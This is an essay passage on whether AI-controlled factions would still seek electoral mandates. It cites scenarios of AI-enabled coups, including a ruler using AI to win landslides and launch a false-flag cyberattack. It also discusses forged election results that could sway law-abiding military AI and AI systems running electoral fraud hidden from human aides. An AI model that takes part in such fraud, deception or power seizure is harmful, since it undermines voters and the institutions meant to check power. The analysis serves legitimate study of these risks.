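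Induced support could be most valuable where votes decide who governs and voters have nothing but their votes to bargain with. In that case, each faction will use its best AI to persuade them. The winner's mandate would survive an honest recount and bind the loser, even if it mostly reflected which faction had the more persuasive software.

The factions might also find a better way than elections to settle their contests. Hadshar speculates that AI could enforce agreements forever, which would let rival powers divide the world's resources once and for all. Factions that reached such an agreement would have no reason to consult voters again.

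### One faction in control

If one faction controls all the machines, a real mandate gives the public nothing to bargain with. The faction can lose a vote by any margin and stay in power. A staged mandate also loses most of its use, because the faction has no one left to bluff within the country.

The faction would have had more reason to stage a show of popular support earlier, while judges, soldiers and legislators could still stop it. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state uses AI to win landslide elections. He then has it carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which is blamed on a foreign power and used to justify emergency powers. He dissolves the legislature only after that. Even a ruler without opponents at home might still want a show of support, to give foreign governments fewer grounds for acting against him. Hadshar notes that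 rival states helped bring down both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

AI systems could be the most important audience for a staged mandate. Davidson and colleagues expect the leaders of an AI-enabled coup to offer legal and moral justifications, as coup leaders do now, but to choose ones that would convince military AI. A system trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. AI systems also tend to have less information than people about their circumstances, and their operators can feed them falsehoods.

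A forged election result could therefore sway an army of law-abiding machines more easily than a human one. A soldier has relatives who voted and can tell him what happened at their polling station. A machine might have only a validly signed certificate to go on. Its designers could require it to act on a change of government only if several independent institutions all confirmed it. A plotter would then have to capture each institution or forge its confirmation. But this safeguard depends on the institutions staying independent, which a single dominant faction would probably not allow for long.

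### Respect without leverage

People in power might also honor a mandate because they think doing so is right. Foreign aid comes close to a fair test of this motive, because its recipients have little leverage over the governments that give it. Rich countries give the world's poor well under 1 percent of their national income and don't let them vote on the amount. Moral concern alone seems more likely to make the powerful somewhat generous than to make them share power. Hadshar adds that people who seize power may be less likely than most to feel such concern.

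Belief in democracy may not last either. *Is democracy a fad* notes that democracy has been spreading for about two centuries, and that trends of that length have often reversed. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years and then stopped. But the spread of Christianity and Islam has not reversed, so we can't predict much about a trend's future from its age.

Rulers may want a mandate even if the public can't help or hurt them. The political scientist Rodney Barker argued in *Legitimating Identities* (2001) that rulers justify their power first to themselves and their immediate staff, and only then to ordinary subjects. If he is right, a ruler with an automated army might still hold elections to justify his power to the few dozen people he sees every day. Davidson argues in his AXRP interview that leaders who want to seize power currently need an ideology their human helpers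 can accept, and that AI staff would reduce that need.

A staged mandate usually works badly for this purpose because the staff who stage it know it is false. But if AI ran the whole fraud, a ruler's remaining aides might never learn that the votes and crowds were invented, and the ruler might prefer not to find out.
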